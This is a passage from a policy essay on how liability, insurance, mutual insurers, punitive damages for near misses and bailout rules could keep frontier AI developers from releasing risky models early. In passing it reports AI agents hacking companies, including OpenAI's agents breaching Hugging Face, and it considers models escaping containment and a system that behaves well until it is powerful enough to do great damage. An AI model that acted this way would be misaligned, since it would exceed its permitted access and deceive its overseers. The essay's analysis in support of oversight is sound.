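Such a fund might make developers more careful than victims' own lawsuits do. If scattered victims had only an even chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay $0.5 billion and would release the model. A fund that held all the claims and could afford good investigators might win nine times out of ten. The developer would then expect to pay $0.9 billion and would wait.

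The main risk is that the government will be lenient with a company it depends on. A developer that expected this would treat the fund as a bailout, so the law would have to require the fund to recover its payouts from the developer responsible. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how, when the American terrorism insurance programme pays part of insurers' losses after an attack, the Treasury must often recover the money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. That is reasonable for terrorism, where the insured businesses are the victims. An AI fund that did the same would charge thousands of uninvolved firms and leave the developer's expected cost near zero.

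### Leaving part of every loss with the developer

Insurance can keep a developer cautious if the developer has to pay part of each loss. Weil (2026) warns in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers have made industries safer only when the rules around them were well designed, and includes such cost-sharing among those rules.

A fixed deductible of $1 billion would give a developer reason to prevent small accidents, but once a loss passed $1 billion, the developer would pay the same however large it became. A percentage share would grow with the loss. If the developer in the example had to pay 10 percent of a $400 billion loss, it would expect to pay $0.4 billion and would release its model. At 25 percent, it would expect to pay $1 billion and would wait. The insurer could pay the victims in full and then collect the developer's share, as the public fund would.

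A share large enough to influence this decision would also ruin the company. A quarter of $400 billion is $100 billion, which is everything this developer owns, so the insurance would protect its victims but not the developer. A company with $500 billion could pay the same amount and survive. A uniform percentage would therefore favour the richest developers.

### Pricing cover before release

Petrol stations in Michigan had fewer leaks once their insurance premiums depended on the condition of their tanks. For AI, the insurer would have to base the premium on the model and set it before release, because raising it at the next renewal would be too late to affect the launch.

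Weil proposes annual policies that cover a whole company instead of a single model. Ordinary updates would not change the price, but the insurer would reassess the risk if the company trained a new frontier model, published the weights of a model it had only hosted, or had a model with abilities beyond those already assessed. Insurers would consider how much computing went into the model, how it did in safety tests and how widely the company was deploying it. They would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous the model was, so a developer could lower its premium by giving them more information.

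For the largest disasters, the premium would still be too small to matter much. Trout suggests that each leading developer carry at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout on policies of a few hundred million dollars. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, a quarter of what the developer gains from releasing early.

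Weil accepts that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, since the insurer would go bankrupt too. Pricing works best for harm that an insurer could pay for in full. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that it would work well even for that harm, because cyber insurers mostly relied on crude measures such as revenue. Weil replies that insurers could hire the same specialists that any other auditor could.

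### Letting the insurer inspect and refuse

If the law forbids releasing a model without insurance, an insurer can demand that the developer fix a weakness before getting coverage. The insurer could also lose money for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep checking for weaknesses.

Some legislators prefer auditors that would have no money at risk. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five such organisations. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, much as issuers of securities chose their rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A strict auditor loses customers, while a lenient one risks its reputation and licence but doesn't pay for the disaster.

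Weil contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894. They had to pay when buildings burned down, so they wanted honest assessments of a dangerous new technology.

Insurers compete for customers, however, so a developer could look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy cover for specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to be unwilling to sell policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint association if they didn't. Either would probably have a monopoly, so developers could not choose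 a more lenient insurer.

A monopoly insurer that could refuse cover would have great power over the industry. CSIS acknowledges that letting unelected private companies set public safety standards is uncomfortable. Trout wouldn't want AI development to stop just because nobody was selling insurance. But an association that had to insure every developer could not threaten to refuse cover. It could only raise the price or add conditions. One compromise would let the insurer refuse to cover a particular release, but not the company as a whole, and let the developer appeal quickly to a regulator.

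### Making other developers pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Nuclear operators owe retrospective premiums on a similar principle.

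The first developer stays careful because it pays before the others do. Suppose four other developers can each pay $75 billion. If the first developer causes a $400 billion disaster, it loses all of its $100 billion, and the other four pay the remaining $300 billion. Its expected cost from releasing early is still $1 billion, so it waits. An early release would also cost each of the other four an expected $0.75 billion and earn them nothing, so they all have a reason to object. Sharing losses equally from the first dollar, as in the earlier example of an industry pool, would weaken the first developer's reason to wait.

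Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, pay for audits and share tools that make models safer, because a rival's accident could cost them billions. They might need an exemption from competition law to cooperate in this way. The cost of any remaining moral hazard would fall on companies that could reduce it, instead of on the public.

Friedman also sees reasons to help a developer before it runs out of money. The developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its collapse might send its staff and models to a less careful company. In either case, the other developers could lend it the money to pay its victims. If it had to repay the loan, it would have much the same reason to be careful as under liability alone.

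Friedman would divide the bill by making riskier companies pay more, and suggests estimating risk from computing, model size and AI revenue. Like revenue-based premiums, these measure a developer's scale better than its care, so the formula needs improving. Careful companies could also lose $75 billion because of a rival they had tried and failed to stop. Friedman notes that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held the first developer liable.

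A mutual insurer would give developers a formal way to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for one that would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. Trout's earlier article says that developers could lend the insurer engineers, as nuclear companies have done, and that it would return any surplus to its members. Because members would share losses, each would need to bear a substantial part of its own to stay cautious. Members would also own the insurer that judged them, so they might agree on lenient standards that let them all release models sooner.

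Trout, Dattani and Kvist could all profit from a law that made insurance compulsory. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they explain that the company is developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need. VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the company's investors, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Friedman and Weil, who also favour making developers share large losses, come from law schools, though both have held fellowships at the Institute for Law & AI.

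Lawfare has also published a rival design, based on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Developers would write binding rules for their industry, and the government could approve or change them. Such a body could punish a careless developer before anyone got hurt. But unlike a mutual insurer, it would not lose money if its rules were too weak.

### Charging for near misses

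A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for all the harm, so Weil proposes making developers pay earlier. When a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

In the example, the harm exceeds what the developer can pay by $300 billion. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the developer has no financial reason to consider $3 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, in which a model escapes from a test and does $100 million of damage before anyone stops it. If a court would add $30 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected cost rises by $3 billion. It already expects to lose $1 billion from a catastrophe, so its total expected cost is about $4 billion, close to the whole expected harm.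 The developer could pay the $30 billion because the smaller accident would leave it in business.

An award 300 times as large as the damage would be hard to defend in court. Judges would have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe that nobody has ever seen. If they thought the catastrophe was a tenth as likely, the right award would be $3 billion.

Developers would also have far more reason to hide their accidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had hacked, and the developers themselves. Mandatory reporting did little to reveal them. California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules don't require an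 independent investigation.

Weil's proposal might cover a breach like that one, since it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which Weil expects to play a part in the gravest disasters too. For punitive damages to work, developers would have to report near misses, and the penalty for concealing one would have to exceed what the developer saved by concealing it. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, but few companies would contribute willingly if a report could cost them $30 billion. Courts could reduce the damages against a developer that had reported promptly, but this would weaken its incentive to prevent the accident.

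### Rescuing a company without its owners

A government may have good reasons to keep a failing developer running, especially if hospitals or the armed forces depend on its models. But it doesn't have to save the shareholders' investment or the executives' jobs. It could cancel the existing shares, appoint new managers, keep the engineers at work and sell the company later.

The owners in the example would then lose their $100 billion whether or not the government stepped in, so their expected cost would stay at $1 billion. Replacing the managers matters too, because the people who decide on a release may own little of the company. In Germany, measures such as dismissing bank managers weakened the effect of expected rescues on risk-taking more than fines did.

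Many employees of AI companies own shares, so cancelling those shares could drive away the people the government most wanted to keep, a problem banks mostly don't have. The government could offer new shares to employees who had no part in the decision to release the model. If the developer belonged to a larger technology company, the parent would have to be liable as well, because cancelling the subsidiary's shares would cost the parent only its investment.

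The hardest part is convincing developers that a rescue would not spare their owners. A law forbidding any rescue that spared them would be stronger than an official's promise, but legislators could still repeal it in a crisis.

### Counting only tested defences

Defences need different terms, because a developer could reasonably release more once they work. The danger is that the developer relaxes its safeguards after the defences are announced but before they work.

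The developer in the earlier example won't release a model with more than $1 billion of expected harm, and its filters leave $1.2 billion. It needs hospitals and banks to install patches that would cut this to $0.9 billion. If it releases the model because they plan to do this, but many hospitals are slow and the patches prevent only a tenth of the harm, the expected harm will be $1.08 billion, which is above the developer's limit.

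A safer rule would leave the release threshold unchanged until independent testers had tried the model against ordinary hospitals and banks, not just the best-defended ones. The threshold would tighten again if a later test showed that the defences had weakened. Several developers already have clauses that let them relax their safeguards when a competitor is careless, so it would help to write the rule for loosening the threshold as defences improve before a developer wants to use it.

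Weil's objection to auditors chosen by developers applies equally to these testers. An insurer would be a better judge because it would have to pay if the defences failed, though only up to its policy limit. A public agency could consider the whole harm if it had enough experts.

Testing takes time, and attackers might get a similar model from someone else in the meantime. Some defences are also hard to test fully. Testers can't release a dangerous virus to see whether a city would contain it, so they would have to rely on drills and on checks of how quickly factories could produce vaccines. The rule would probably delay model releases longest in biology. That would slow medical research, but biology is also where a mistaken belief in society's defences could kill the most people.

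### Making developers help pay for defences

If hospitals must spend $500 million to protect themselves from a new model, the developer has no financial reason to consider that cost. Suppose the developer expects to pay $500 million in damages because the model's victims have only an even chance of winning in court. After paying those damages, it would still gain $800 million from releasing the model, so it would release it. If it also had to pay for the hospitals' protection, its gain would fall to $300 million and it would wait.

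The charge would have to depend on the release, since a flat annual levy, like a flat premium, would not affect the decision.

Fire insurance is an early example of an industry supporting shared defences. Trout and colleagues describe how the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. A mutual insurer for AI could similarly pay the maintainers of open-source software to fix flaws, since every attack this prevented would save its members money.

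It would be harder to decide how much each developer owed, because a patch can protect a hospital from many models, and five companies with similar models could each blame the other four. Developers that paid for defences might also gain influence over which ones get built, feel entitled to rely on them, or cut their own safety budgets by the amount they paid. A developer's contribution should therefore not count as evidence that a release is safe.

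### Pricing disasters that have never happened

Insurers usually set prices using past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe to provide that data. Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Most insurers that sell the relevant policies have to take part, and at least 90 percent respond. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear plants exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

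An AI version would make insurers think through disasters they might otherwise ignore, and could reveal defences worth building now. Trout finds that insurers price rare dangers fairly well when they have at least considered them. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 without great difficulty, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

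But the exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost, not how likely it is. It might show that an attack would do $400 billion of harm, but it would not show that a particular release made the attack 1 percent likely, or which developer was more careful. Insurers would still need to test the models themselves.

### Disasters too large for insurers

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no group of insurers could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers could offer AI cover in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

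AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurred. The bonds would keep developers careful only if developers had to offer higher returns for more dangerous models.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back insurers against the most extreme losses. CSIS also recommends preparing a federal backstop.

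The order of payment matters here as much as in Friedman's scheme. If a $2 billion private policy paid first and the government covered everything above it, the backstop would work like a bailout agreed in advance. The developer's $100 billion would be safe, and its expected cost would fall from $1 billion to the price of its insurance.

Weil argues that good incentives to prevent smaller accidents would also help prevent large ones. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring reduce the risk of both. This is plausible for a model that escapes during testing, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great damage, because there might be no small accidents to learn from.

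### Foreign developers and published weights

An American court may struggle to collect from a developer in China, but a country can control access to its own market. CSIS gives the example of shipping, where nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. Governments could similarly require liability insurance for any model that a foreign company sells to local businesses or runs in local data centres.

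This would not stop a criminal from downloading a model's weights from abroad. Published weights also make annual insurance inadequate, wherever the developer is. Suppose the 1 percent chance of a $400 billion disaster is spread evenly over the five years after publication. A one-year policy would account for only $0.8 billion of the $4 billion in expected harm. The insurer could then decline to renew while people still had copies of the weights.

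Before publishing the weights, the developer would therefore need to buy insurance for the whole period or post a bond, as Texas oil producers do for their wells. This might cost little for a weak model, but for a dangerous one it could cost more than a university or small company can afford, which would effectively ban them from releasing it. Courts would also have to decide whether the developer was responsible for harm done after someone else removed the model's safeguards.

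### Extinction

No compensation fund, insurance policy or rescue would matter after a disaster that killed everyone. Weil acknowledges that even unlimited liability gives developers too little reason to prevent harm so severe that courts could no longer function. Punitive damages for near misses could still help, because a developer would pay them before such a disaster, but only if a smaller accident came first and someone recognised it as a near miss.

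An insurer couldn't pay a claim for human extinction either, because it wouldn't survive. Weil therefore wants public oversight to continue for the risks that premiums don't reflect. To prevent extinction, the overseers would need the power to block a release and, in some cases, to stop a developer from training the model.
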